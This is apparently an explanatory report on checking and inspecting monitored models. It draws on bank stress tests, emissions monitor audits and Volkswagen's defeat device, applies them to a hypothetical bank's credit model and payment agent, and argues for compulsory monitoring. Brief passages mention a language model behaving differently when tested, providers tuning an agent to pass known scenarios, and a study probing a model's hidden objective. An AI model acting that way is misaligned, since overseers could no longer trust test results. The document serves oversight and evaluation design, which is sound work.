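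A supervisor can deter gaming by keeping its models secret, and for years the Federal Reserve disclosed its own only in part. Yaron Leitner and Basil Williams (2023) point out that a bank that cannot predict how the test will treat a loan may refuse to make it, even when the loan is sound. Banks also complain that they cannot challenge a model they have never seen, although it determines how much capital they must hold. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve proposed publishing its models and inviting comment on each year's scenarios before using them. One of its governors, Michael Barr, objected that this would weaken the tests.

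The two sides are partly talking about different things, the model and the scenario. A supervisor can publish how its model works and still surprise banks with the scenario, for instance by having interest rates rise one year and fall the next. A bank that knows the model but not the scenario can improve its result only by being safer in most scenarios. Inviting comment on the scenario in advance gives up much of that advantage.

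### Guidance on model risk

The Basel check and the stress tests cover a few kinds of model, and US supervisors rely on guidance for the rest. In the best-known version, from 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency asked banks to check that each model's design is sound, monitor the model in use, and compare its predictions with outcomes. They also called for "effective challenge" from people who are independent of the developers and have enough authority to force changes.

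The guidance was already in place when JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on credit derivatives in 2012, in the London Whale affair. That January, the unit responsible had switched to a new value at risk model, which cut its reported risk by about half. JPMorgan's own review found that the model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two rates instead of their average, which understated market volatility. The bank had independent reviewers, as the guidance describes, but they approved the model under pressure from the unit, which wanted it soon because the old model showed the unit exceeding its risk limit.

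In April 2026 the Federal Reserve, the Comptroller's office and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the 2011 text with guidance that relies more on each bank to judge how much a model matters. The guidance is not binding, and it excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are new and changing quickly. If the invented bank were American, the guidance would cover its credit model but not the agent that moves customers' money.

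### Testing a smokestack monitor

Many US power plants must continuously measure the pollution in their chimneys. The plant's owner runs the monitor, and under the Acid Rain Program the readings determine how many emission allowances the plant must surrender. A monitor that reads too low saves the owner money, so the rules also require tests of the monitor's accuracy.

Each day, the plant feeds gas of known concentration into the instrument and checks the reading. Each quarter, it repeats this at several concentrations. Once or twice a year comes the *relative accuracy test audit*. A testing team puts separate equipment into the chimney and measures the same gas by an official reference method while the plant runs normally. It makes at least nine such comparisons and computes

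relative accuracy = (|d| + c) / R

Here d is the average difference between the two measurements, R is the average reference measurement, and c is a margin for chance. For nine runs, c equals 2.306 × s/√9, where s is the standard deviation of the differences. For sulphur dioxide, the result normally has to be 10% or less.

Suppose the reference method averages 200 parts per million and the monitor 192, and the differences have a standard deviation of 6. The margin c is about 4.6, so the relative accuracy is (8 + 4.6)/200 = 6.3%, and the monitor passes. Because the relative accuracy is below 7.5%, the plant can wait a year instead of six months for its next audit.

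But the monitor reads low by 8, which is more than the margin of 4.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The plant must then multiply its later readings by 1 + 8/192 ≈ 1.04, even if the error was unintentional.

The rules also remove the incentive to switch a monitor off. When data are missing, the plant must fill the gap with substitute values, which become less favourable to it the longer the gap lasts and the less reliable the monitor has been. If the monitor has worked less than 80% of the time, the plant must report the highest concentration it could emit.

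The plant usually hires and pays the testing company, which has to meet a standard of competence. Environmental agencies can watch the audit and receive the hourly data. They can also check the data against independent measurements. Valerie Karplus, Shuang Zhang and Douglas Almond (2018) did this in China, comparing chimney monitors with satellite measurements after a stricter limit on sulphur dioxide took effect in 2014. The monitors recorded a large fall, but satellite measurements did not confirm this in the regions with the strictest new limits, which suggests that some plants there under-reported their emissions.

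When a test happens at known times, people can behave differently during it. Some US monitors of outdoor air sample only one day in six, on a published schedule. Using satellite data, Eric Zou (2021) found that the air near these monitors was dirtier on the days when they were off. The difference was under 2%, but it suggests that polluters responded to the schedule, since no natural process follows a six-day cycle.

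### Volkswagen's defeat device

Between 2009 and 2015, Volkswagen sold nearly half a million diesel cars in the US with software that detected official emissions tests. The laboratory test followed a fixed pattern on rollers, which the software detected from the steering wheel's position, the speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had run. The pollution controls worked fully during a test, but the software weakened them on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides.

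In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable equipment into three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. The two Volkswagens passed the laboratory test on rollers, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. More laboratory testing would not have found this excess. The third car, from another maker, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so road driving alone did not explain the difference.

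Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars for a software update. California's regulators retested them and found the emissions still too high. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, more than a year after the road tests were published. It did so because US authorities had refused to approve the following year's models without an explanation, which threatened to stop sales.

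US regulators had seen something similar in 1998, when seven makers of truck engines settled a case over software that used more fuel-efficient but dirtier settings on long highway journeys. The regulators then widened the tests for trucks but kept relying mainly on the predictable laboratory cycle for cars.

The US and the EU both changed how they test emissions after the Volkswagen scandal. The US Environmental Protection Agency told manufacturers that it might test any car under any conditions that could reasonably occur in normal use. From 2017 the EU required road tests for new car models, at first allowing nitrogen oxide emissions of up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit.

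Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat on emissions tests, but a language model may behave differently in a test without anyone intending it, and its developer may not know. Comparing test results with measurements from ordinary use can expose either case, as long as someone knows what to measure.

### What carries over to AI

The graded response in the Basel rules would suit the bank's credit model, and could work better there than in trading. With 1,000 completed loans and a normal error rate of 4%, the bank would expect 40 errors. Boundaries at about 48 and 64 errors would give a sound model roughly the same chances of a yellow or red result as in the Basel table. If the error rate doubled to 8%, the model would be red about 97% of the time, compared with 3% for a trading model whose exceptions doubled. This is because 40 expected errors provide far more information than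 2.5 expected exceptions. However, the bank would have to wait a year for labels, whereas a trading desk learns the outcome the next day.

The smokestack audit also works for any monitoring tool with a better measurement to compare it against. The bank's automated grader flagged 3% of conversations as bad when the true rate was about 1.3%, so it would fail a 10% accuracy limit by a wide margin unless the bank corrected it. Human reviewers would have to serve as the reference method, and they are a weaker one. Chemists can check their reference equipment against gas of known concentration, but there is no equivalent standard for "explained the fee clearly", and two reviewers may disagree. In most cases, the bank can use its own records to determine whether a payment went to the wrong person.

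| Feature | What it depends on | Credit model | Customer-service agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count of errors with graded consequences | Outcomes that arrive in time and that nobody disputes | Yes, a year late | For wrong payments, but not for the quality of answers |
| Comparison of the monitor with a reference method | A more accurate measurement | Yes, with repayment records | Partly, with human reviewers |
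| Unfavourable values for missing data | A known worst case | Yes | Yes |
| Stress test against a set limit | A measurable loss and some history of bad times | Yes | Only for faults such as failed lookups |
| Safety case | Assessors able to judge the argument | Yes | Yes |
| Measurement in ordinary use | Access to real records | Yes | Yes, if the provider and the bank share them |

Substitute values for missing data may be the easiest feature to copy, and none of the AI standards described above has an equivalent. If the agent's provider lost the traces for 5% of payment conversations, a standard could require the provider to assume that those conversations went wrong as often as in the worst month of the past year. The provider would then have a reason to keep its logging working, and nobody would have to prove that it lost the traces on purpose.

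The safety case is attractive for the agent because it is the only one of these features that does not need a countable outcome, but it also relies the most on the person who reads it. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation says that no jurisdiction has the technical capacity to assess safety cases for automated driving in the depth the UN text envisages. Carmakers have an interest in saying so, but the problem could be worse for language models, which supervisors have had less time to learn about than cars.

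## How compliance would be checked

Suppose a standard contained the performance clause from the earlier example, which limits how long the bank's monitoring may take to detect a doubled error rate and how often it may raise a false alarm. The bank would have to keep a file of evidence that its monitoring meets these limits, because an inspector can't tell this by looking at the model. The inspector would then have to check that the file is accurate.

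### The evidence file

| Document | Example for the credit model | How an inspector could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring plan | A test of all newly completed loans every month, and the name of the person who responds to alarms | Compare the plan with the software's own log of when it ran |
| Thresholds, with reasons | An error limit of 7% and an alarm level of 10,000 | Recalculate them from the costs and the permitted rate of false alarms |
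| Scenario set | A recession in which 15% of borrowers are unemployed | Ask who chose it, and look in past loans for conditions it leaves out |
| Test results | An error rate of 7.8% in the harsher recession, above the limit | Rerun some of the tests from the raw data |
| Alarm history | Every alarm with its date, including false ones | Run the monitoring again on old data and see whether the same alarms appear |
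| Record of actions | Who reviewed each alarm, what they decided and when | Check that the decision took effect in the lending software |

The inspector should pick some alarms and trace each one to the resulting action. They should also pick some known failures, such as complaints about wrong payments, and check whether the monitoring detected them, because checking only alarms would miss the faults that didn't trigger one.

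The dates in the file also matter, because a limit of 7% means little if the bank chose it after seeing a result of 6.8%. The bank could send its limits and scenarios to the inspector before it runs the tests, so that nobody can adjust them afterwards.

An empty alarm history can be a warning sign. The daily drift test described earlier should produce about 18 false alarms a year, and the chance of it producing none is less than 1 in 100 million. If a year's history is empty, it is much more likely that the test stopped running or somebody deleted the alarms.

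### Qualifying a tool

The file is reliable only if the tools that produced it are reliable. Carmakers and aircraft makers have the same problem with the software they use to build and check other software. They deal with it through *tool qualification*, which means collecting evidence that a tool is reliable enough for a particular job. According to *FTP 1055 Rev 3*, aviation rules call for qualification when a tool eliminates, reduces or automates a required step and nobody verifies the tool's output.

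ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, bases the amount of evidence required for a tool on whether a fault in the tool could introduce an error into the product or fail to detect one, and on how likely somebody is to prevent or notice the tool's mistake.

| Could the tool introduce or miss an error? | Confidence that its mistakes would come to light | Tool confidence level | Qualification needed? |
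|---|---|---|---|
| No | Any | TCL1 | No |
| Yes | High | TCL1 | No |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 | Yes |
| Yes | Low or unknown | TCL3 | Yes |

The levels describe how much confidence in the tool is required, so TCL1 is the least demanding. Semiconductor Engineering's *Demystifying EDA Support For ISO 26262 Tool Qualification*, a sponsored article, criticizes some suppliers for advertising TCL1 as if it were the best grade.

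*The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Development* (Bagnara, 2021) lists four methods for qualifying a software tool: experience from past use, a review of how the developer built it, tests of the tool, and development under a safety standard. For a tool at tool confidence level 3 (TCL3) used in the most safety-critical parts of a car, ISO 26262 recommends the first two methods and highly recommends the last two.

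The answer to the first question is yes, because the bank's automated grader can miss a bad conversation. If staff also read a large random sample of conversations every month, they would probably notice if the grader stopped working, and the bank could argue for a lower level. Without that sample, the grader would be TCL3. According to *Organization of machine learning based product development as per ISO 26262* (2019), several machine-learning tools are expected to fall into TCL2 or TCL3 because other methods rarely reveal the tools' mistakes, and their complexity could make them difficult to qualify.

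Under DO-330, the aviation standard, the tool qualification level (TQL) depends on how the developer uses the tool and also on how much harm the finished software could do. The software is rated from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where its effects would be minor. TQL-1 is the strictest qualification level. The levels below come from LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications*.

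| How the developer uses the tool | Software level A | Software level B | Software level C | Software level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its output goes into the aircraft | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| It checks software, and its results justify skipping other steps | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| It only checks software | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At the bank, software that automatically retrained and deployed the credit model would belong in the first row. A drift detector would belong in the last row, but would move to the middle one if the bank skipped its yearly model review whenever the detector had raised no alarm. An AI standard could copy this distinction, because a bank that relies on a tool instead of people should have stronger evidence that the tool works.

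If a supplier won't provide the documents that TQL-4 requires, the user may add the missing evidence, or may qualify the tool at TQL-5 and give up the right to skip the other steps (Pothon, 2013, *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*). The bank could likewise keep its human reviewers if the supplier of a commercial grader revealed little about how the grader works. Pothon adds that other industries can use DO-330, but each must first define its own criteria and levels. For AI, somebody would have to decide how serious a wrong payment is compared with an unjustified refusal of credit.

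Both standards require the user of a tool to show that it works in the environment and with the settings they will use. Bagnara therefore calls talk of "certified tools" a marketing hoax. Semiconductor Engineering gives certificates more weight, at least as part of a good package of tests and documents from the supplier. Bagnara's company and the sponsors of such articles sell to the same engineers, so both views may reflect commercial interests. Bagnara's view seems safer for the bank, because a certificate for a drift detector would not show that it detects a rise in defaults among this bank's borrowers.

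Engineers developed these procedures for tools such as compilers, which should give the same output every time they run on the same input. A grader based on a language model may give different outputs, so the bank would also have to keep the grader on one version and run each test case several times.

### Planting faults to test the monitor

An inspector can test a monitor by planting faults, called *seeded faults*, and counting how many it detects. For the credit model, the inspector might add defaults in one district, break a data feed or restore an old version of the model. For the agent, they might insert conversations that are known to end in a wrong payment. These tests should run on copies of the systems so that they don't put customers' money at risk.

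Suppose a standard requires a monitor to find 90% of faults, and the monitor finds 54 of the 60 that an inspector planted. The estimated detection rate is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 80% to 95%. The true rate could be 85%, so the inspector can't confirm from this test that the monitor meets the requirement.

The next table shows how many faults a monitor would have to find to establish, with 95% confidence, that its true detection rate is at least 90%. The last column is for a good monitor, which finds 95% of faults in the long run.

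| Faults planted | Faults it must find | Chance that the good monitor passes |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 29 | 23% |
| 60 | 59 | 19% |
| 120 | 114 | 61% |
| 300 | 279 | 95% |

With 60 faults, the test would fail the good monitor about four times in five. A standard that states a detection rate also has to state how many faults to plant, or inspectors will either pass weak monitors or fail good ones. The faults must also differ from one another, because inspectors learn little more from 300 copies of the same fault than from one.

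A monitor that raised an alarm every day would find all 300, so the inspector should also include plenty of unaltered data and count the false alarms.

Planted faults may be easier to find than real ones, since an inspector can plant only faults that somebody has thought of. They also tend to be sudden and to occur one at a time, whereas the three Anthropic faults of 2025 overlapped. The share of faults a monitor finds also depends on the mix of easy and hard ones. Suppose it finds 49 of 50 easy planted faults and 5 of 10 hard ones, or 90% overall. If half of all real faults are hard, and the monitor finds each kind at the same rate as in the test, it will find only 74% of them.

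The bank can look for this problem in its own records. If complaints revealed 12 real faults last year and the monitor had caught only 6 of them, the monitor's true detection rate is very unlikely to be 90%. This comparison tends to understate the rate a little, because faults that the monitor catches early may never lead to complaints.

Tool qualification in the car industry sometimes relies on a similar test. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) describes qualifying an existing tool by running it on a set of test cases, and argues that a subset of the possible cases is enough. This is reasonable for a tool with a precise specification. The choice of cases matters more for a bank's agent, because nobody can write a complete specification of what might go wrong with it.

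### Three companies, three sets of logs

So far, the bank has dealt with one outside company, the agent's provider. Suppose the provider buys the underlying language model from a third company, which runs it on its own servers. Each of the three companies then holds part of the evidence.

| Company | What it can see | What it needs others to tell it |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | Requests to the model, the model's replies, faults on its servers | Whether the money reached the right person |
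| Agent's provider | Conversations, the agent's instructions, its requests to look up accounts and make payments | Changes to the model, and complaints to the bank |
| Bank | Account lookups, payments, complaints | Changes to the agent or the model, and faults on either company's servers |

Participants in the workshops Rao and colleagues held for NIST had not settled who should monitor or fix such a system. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?" At the bank, only the model company can repair the model, but the bank can stop the payments at once, so it needs to hear about a serious fault before anyone has found the cause.

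Delays add up along the chain. Suppose the model company has 24 hours to notify the agent's provider, which has another 24 hours to notify the bank. If the fault affects ten customers a day, 20 more could lose money before the bank is notified. A standard could set one time limit for the whole chain, or have the model company alert everyone at once. The bank also has to warn the agent's provider and the model company, because it is likely to be the first to learn that money went to the wrong place.

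The AI Act helps only partly. For high-risk systems, Article 25 requires a written agreement in which component suppliers promise to give the provider the information and technical access it needs. The agent is probably not high-risk, so the bank would have to negotiate these terms itself. If the bank changed the agent's purpose and let it assess loan applicants, the bank could legally become the provider, with the provider's duties. If the agent's provider sold it for that purpose, the provider would have those duties, even if it were based outside the EU. The Act, in the version published by Osborne Clarke, covers foreign providers whose systems' output is used in the Union.

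EU data-protection law allows the companies to share logs under certain conditions. The bank would normally be the *controller*, which decides why and how to use customers' data. The agent's provider and the model company would be *processors*, which may use the data only on the bank's instructions. The bank has to authorise the model company's involvement. If the model company wanted to train its next model on the conversations, it would need its own legal basis, because it would be acting for its own purposes. All three must have a stated purpose, use no more data than that purpose requires, and delete the data when they no longer need it. They must meet further conditions to send logs outside the EU.

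Most alarms need no personal data. The bank could tell the provider that version 3.2 of the agent had chosen the wrong one of two matching names 12 times since nine o'clock. To find the cause, the provider might need the traces, with the real names and account numbers replaced by invented ones. These traces would usually still count as personal data, because the bank could link them back to customers. An inspector could visit the bank to read the few full conversations that matter, without taking copies away.

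### When the results expire

A test result describes only the version the bank tested. One of the NIST participants complained that evaluations by outsiders are "often one-off events", and one of the open questions Rao and colleagues list is what should trigger a new evaluation.

Aviation again offers a method. The US aviation regulator's guidance, FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), calls for a *change impact analysis* when a qualified tool or its operating environment changes. The developer works out what the change could affect and repeats the relevant checks instead of starting again. For the bank, the analysis might look like this:

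| Change | Results to renew | Results that can probably stand |
|---|---|---|
| The model company replaces the model behind the agent | The simulated rate of wrong payments, and the grader's sensitivity and specificity | Tests of the code that compares payments with confirmations |
| The bank retrains the credit model | The normal error rate, the stress tests and the seeded-fault test | The reasons for the 7% limit |
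| The bank updates its drift detector | The tool's qualification and the seeded-fault test | The credit model's stress tests |
| The agent starts to handle joint accounts | The scenario set and every result that depends on it | Qualification of tools that the change does not affect |

The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system. Changes that the provider planned and assessed in advance don't count, so the bank could describe its yearly retraining in the original assessment, along with the tests that each new version must pass. The European Commission has planned guidelines on which changes count as substantial.

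The bank can renew its results only if it knows that something has changed, so it could run the same 500 simulated conversations every night to catch unannounced changes. If the agent normally handles about 475 of them correctly, that number would rarely vary by more than about ten by chance. If it fell to 450 one night, the bank would have good reason to call the provider. Results should also expire after a fixed period, perhaps a year, because customers change even if the software stays the same.

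### Keeping some scenarios secret

If the provider knows every scenario, it can adjust the agent to pass them without making it safer, much as banks and carmakers have done with predictable tests. An inspector could test the agent on 200 published scenarios and 200 secret ones of similar difficulty. If the agent passed 98% of the published scenarios but only 90% of the secret ones, the gap would probably not be due to chance.

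Test scenarios are hard to keep secret when an agent runs on its provider's servers, because the provider's logs will contain each scenario the inspector uses. If the inspector has 1,000 scenarios, draws 200 at random every year and returns them to the pool, the provider will have seen about half of them after three years. The inspector would therefore have to retire scenarios after use and keep writing new ones.

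The inspector can publish retired scenarios so that the bank and the provider can see why the agent failed and object if the expected answer was wrong. The chance to object matters because even public benchmarks have contained many wrong answers. Other banks can also use the published scenarios as new material for their own tests.

### Who would do the inspecting

An inspector of the credit model needs to know enough statistics to see that a result of 54 out of 60 does not prove a true rate of 90%, enough about lending to judge whether a recession scenario is realistic, and enough about software to rerun the tests. Few people have all three skills, so the inspection probably needs a small team.

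The team also has to be independent. One NIST participant asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring given so many compliance failures. A firm that sold the bank its drift detector should not inspect it, and a firm that gets most of its income from the bank will find it hard to report a failure. A supervisor could reduce this pressure by choosing the inspector and having the bank pay.

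An inspector's independence is of little use without access to the system. Rao and colleagues cite an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. Success depended heavily on seeing samples of the training data, and the team without them failed. An inspector who could only talk to the bank's agent would be in a similar position to that team.

The bank may assess its own credit model, but the AI Act requires an outside assessor, called a *notified body*, for some other systems, including many in medical devices. An authority must verify and designate a body before it can do this work under the Act, according to the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's regulator of telecoms and other networks.

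Few such bodies seem to exist. The European Commission's *Article 35* requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list, and anyone drafting a requirement should check the current number there. An unsigned guide from Standard Intelligence says there were "only a small number" in early 2026 and that several member states had yet to set up the authority that designates them. The guide is weak evidence by itself, but people in the business describe the same delay. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* reports that some countries are behind in appointing these authorities. In July 2026, the German association of technical inspection companies, whose members would gain from the work, called for Germany to set up the process quickly, according to Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026).

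Public authorities are short of specialists too. The EU unit that evaluates the most capable models had 36 staff in July 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Inspecting lenders would be a separate task, but it would require some of the same specialists. Suppose a country has 400 lenders with one credit model each, and an inspection takes one person 25 working days. If each inspector works 200 days a year, inspecting every model annually would require 50 inspectors. If each lender also updated its model twice a year and each update took ten days to check, the country would need 90 inspectors.

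Companies can already buy voluntary certification. TÜV AUSTRIA's *Vertrauenswürdige KI*, a press release from September 2026, advertises one such scheme, TRUSTIFAI. Advertising does not show how well a scheme detects faults. A trial in which outsiders test systems in real use provides better evidence.

### What a pilot in Singapore found

The most relevant trial is the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which Singapore's AI Verify Foundation and its parent, a government agency, launched in February 2025. It paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. Participants came from Singapore and eight other places, and from ten industries, including banking. Each system had to be in use or about to go into use, and an outside firm had to test it. The firms tested the whole application, not just the language model, and did not check paperwork.

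AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* reports that testers found it difficult to decide what to test. They rarely used standard benchmarks, except to look for harmful content in systems open to the public. Nobody had suitable test data ready, so people and AI models had to create it for each system. Most testers relied on human reviewers, automated graders or both, and many warned that the automated graders needed careful checking. The foundation also recommends testing the steps inside an application, which it considers necessary for agents. The Singapore Economic Development Board reports that human experts were essential at every stage, from designing the tests to interpreting the results.

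These findings suggest that an inspector could not arrive at the bank with a ready-made test. Writing one would take time and require the bank's help, which would make it harder to keep the scenarios secret. The pilot was designed to collect good practice, so although it shows that outsiders can test live systems, it did not measure how many faults they miss or whether the systems worked better afterwards. A person was involved in the application's work in 12 of the 17 cases, so the results may apply less well to an agent that makes payments by itself.

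An Australian government pilot in late 2024 is less useful here because it did not involve certification. Staff from 21 agencies tried out a draft form for assessing the impact of AI projects, according to the Digital Transformation Agency's *Findings and recommendations*.

Participants in Singapore asked for industry standards on what to test and how, and for a system to accredit testing firms. The first result was voluntary guidelines. AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* lists the four risks they initially covered: invented answers, undesirable content, disclosure of data and vulnerability to attack. None of these clearly covers an agent that confuses two customers with the same name and pays the wrong one.

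## The argument for a requirement and its objections

The guidelines that followed the Singapore pilot are voluntary, and so is most of what the bank might do to monitor and stress-test its systems. The argument for making it compulsory has four premises:

1. Organisations monitor and stress-test too little when the choice is theirs.
2. The tools would catch enough harm, early enough to matter.
3. A requirement would lead organisations to use the tools, and not only to write documents about them.
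4. The benefit would exceed the cost.

The argument needs all four, and the evidence is much better for the first than for the second.

### How much organisations monitor by choice

The best data come from American hospitals. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, used a 2024 survey with a 51% response rate. Among hospitals with predictive AI, such as models that estimate a patient's risk of readmission, 79% evaluated or monitored at least some models after putting them into use, but only 58% did so for all or most of them. More worryingly, 18% of hospitals did not know whether they evaluated or monitored their models in use.

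A January 2025 study by University of Minnesota researchers found lower rates of checking. It used the 2023 round of the same survey, with 2,425 hospitals. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals fall short evaluating AI biases, study suggests*, 61% of hospitals with such models checked their accuracy and 44% checked them for bias. Chang and colleagues report 80% and 73% for the same year, probably because they include hospitals that checked only a few of their models. Their figures for hospitals that checked all or most models are 63% and 44%. By 2024, those figures had risen to 71% for accuracy and 57% for bias. Comparing the Minnesota study's 61% with the 82% that Chang and colleagues give for 2024 would overstate the improvement, putting it at a third.

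Three other surveys cover different groups. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) reports what 93 mostly large health insurers told regulators in 16 US states. *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* and *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (2024) are surveys of people who build machine learning systems.

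| Survey | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 79% of hospitals monitor some models, 58% all or most | Half the hospitals did not reply |
| Humphreys | 63 insurers test for drift, 25 do not | No information on how well they test |
| *Understanding Practitioners Perspectives* | 77% monitor, 47% with automated tools | 91 people, recruited online |
| *Naming the Pain* | Under 40% of models in production are monitored | Rests on participants' own estimates |

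Firms that buy AI systems often rely on the supplier's assurances about them. *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports some results of the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey of the subject with the FCA. About 100 firms completed the full questionnaire, and outside companies supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these outside systems in depth, while 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances.

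None of these surveys reports how many organisations run stress tests, so the stress-testing half of the first premise has no comparable evidence. The surveys also don't show which models go unmonitored, and 58% might be enough if the only models hospitals don't monitor are those that schedule appointments.

Incentives are a better reason to expect too little monitoring. Participants in the NIST workshops told Rao and colleagues that customers have no incentive to pay extra for monitoring, that developers and deployers have little reason to worry about harm to other people, and that organisations gain nothing by reporting incidents. Competition rewards whoever releases first. Some participants also blamed internal bureaucracy, because an organisation can take months to approve a field study.

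At the bank, these incentives depend on the kind of harm. The bank loses money on every default, so it has good reason to watch for defaults even if no law requires it. When its model refuses a reliable applicant, the bank loses only a little interest, so it has much less reason to look for that mistake, even though the applicant may lose a home or a business.

Banks and insurers that met the Bank of England's supervisors in late 2025 saw no immediate need for AI-specific rules, according to Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026). The hospital figures give this view some support, since checks became more common within a year even though no law required hospitals to monitor every model. But in May 2024 a federal anti-discrimination rule required hospitals to make reasonable efforts to find bias in such tools, so the increase in bias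 checks may not have been entirely voluntary. Hospitals with higher operating margins, or in a larger group, were also more likely to check for bias, so if checks remain voluntary, patients of poor, independent hospitals may be the last to benefit.

### Harm detected and harm avoided

Researchers have measured how quickly monitoring detects a fault, how often it misses one and how often it raises a false alarm. No published study appears to have compared harm at organisations that monitor their AI systems with harm at similar organisations that do not.

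*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026), about an AI agent built into hospital records, notes that working examples of continuous oversight "remain rare" in medicine. It cites a review of 35 governance frameworks and says that such work lacks data from actual use. It also cites a study of AI note-taking in 8,527 patient visits that measured doctors' burnout and the time they spent on notes, but not whether the notes were accurate. The paper's own system combines experiments, feedback from clinicians and technical monitoring. This shows that continuous oversight is feasible in a hospital, but not that it protects patients.

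An alarm can also be correct and come too late. Suppose the credit model's error rate doubles from 4% to 8%, and the bank's monitoring detects this after 600 completed loans. With 1,000 loans a year and a year's wait for each label, the alarm comes about 19 months after the change. By then the bank has made 1,600 loans, with 64 more defaults than normal. How much monitoring has saved depends on when somebody would have noticed anyway:

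| Without monitoring, the bank would notice after | Extra defaults without monitoring | Extra defaults with monitoring | Defaults avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 80 | 64 | 16 |
| 3 years | 120 | 64 | 56 |
| 5 years | 200 | 64 | 136 |

The case for a requirement is stronger for the bank's agent, because its faults can be detected within days. Anthropic took 30 days to begin fixing the fault that sent requests to the wrong servers. If a fault in the agent harmed ten customers a day, detecting it after 4 days instead of 30 would spare 260 customers, provided someone then stopped the payments.

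A supervisor could measure the benefit by introducing a requirement in stages. It might randomly choose half of a country's 400 lenders to start a year before the others, then compare how long faulty models stayed in use in each group. If one model in 20 failed each year, each group would have about ten failures, so the comparison would reveal only a large effect. Rare, severe harm is even harder to measure. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* cites research showing that it takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving to demonstrate differences in severe outcomes between driving systems.

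Demanding such proof before requiring anything would be unreasonable, since nobody can collect it until many organisations monitor in a comparable way. But the lack of proof is a reason to start with systems whose faults show quickly and to include a review date in the standard.

### Real use or paperwork

The insurers' answers show that written principles and practice can differ. According to NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, nearly 92% of the insurers had principles for governing AI based on NAIC's own. Yet 25 insurers did not test for drift, so at least 17 had principles but no drift test, though some of these may not have had a model in use yet.

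Measures can also lose their meaning once people have a reason to influence them, a problem known as *Goodhart's law*. Participants in the NIST workshops named it as a major challenge for monitoring. Suppose a standard judged the bank by how quickly its staff closed alarms. The average time could fall from five days to one because staff investigated alarms faster or because they closed them without investigating. The participants also mentioned the *streetlight effect*, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. The bank can measure its agent's daily downtime much more easily than how often the agent misleads customers about fees, so under a vague requirement it would probably track mainly downtime.

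California, for example, required companies testing self-driving cars to report their miles driven and each *disengagement*, when the automated system stopped driving during a test. The reports look like a comparison of companies, though the state's vehicle agency did not intend them as one. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* explains that the comparison fails because companies chose their own routes, vehicles and testing strategies, and did not have to include tests on private roads or in other states. A company could report fewer disengagements per mile by driving on easier roads. California has since expanded what companies must report, so the new figures are also hard to compare with the old ones.

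Several US crash reports can describe the same crash, some of their information is unverified, and the counts lack a denominator. The paper recommends agreeing on the conditions and the basis for comparison before using such figures to rank companies.

These problems count more against weak requirements than against requirements in general. If a test uses planted faults, the bank can't pass it by writing a better plan. Even a duty to plan can change behaviour, as Bennear found for toxic releases.

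The other worry is that a standard may soon be out of date. Rao and colleagues quote a warning by Manheim and colleagues that standards written today "are unlikely to be sufficient in a year". A standard written in 2022 would probably not have mentioned agents that make payments. This risk favors performance clauses over lists of approved tools. A performance clause still needs a list of faults to look for, and that list will become outdated. A standards body could put it in an annex and revise it more often than the rest of the standard.

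### Costs and small firms

The official cost figures are old forecasts that cover far more than monitoring. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the European Commission estimated that complying would cost about €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The supporting study, led by the think tank CEPS, estimated that a quality management system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 for a company that had none, and about €71,000 a year to maintain.

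The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), the proposal that led to the 2026 amendment, estimates savings of €297 million to €433 million. That estimate covers the whole package, including postponed deadlines and less registration, so it doesn't show what a common monitoring plan would have cost. The Commission made no impact assessment because it considered the changes technical and saw no policy options worth comparing. Weighing the dropped plan's costs against its benefits would also require an estimate of the harm it would have prevented, and nobody has published one.

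The Commission says that compliance weighs disproportionately on smaller companies. An example with lenders supports this. Suppose a monitoring programme costs $50,000 a year whatever the lender's size, a credit model fails once in ten years, and monitoring ends each failure a year sooner. As in the earlier example, an extra year with a failing model costs a lender $100,000 if it makes 1,000 loans a year, and the loss grows in proportion to the number of loans. Monitoring would therefore save that lender an average of $10,000 a year, and a lender would need to make 5,000 loans a year to recover the programme's cost.

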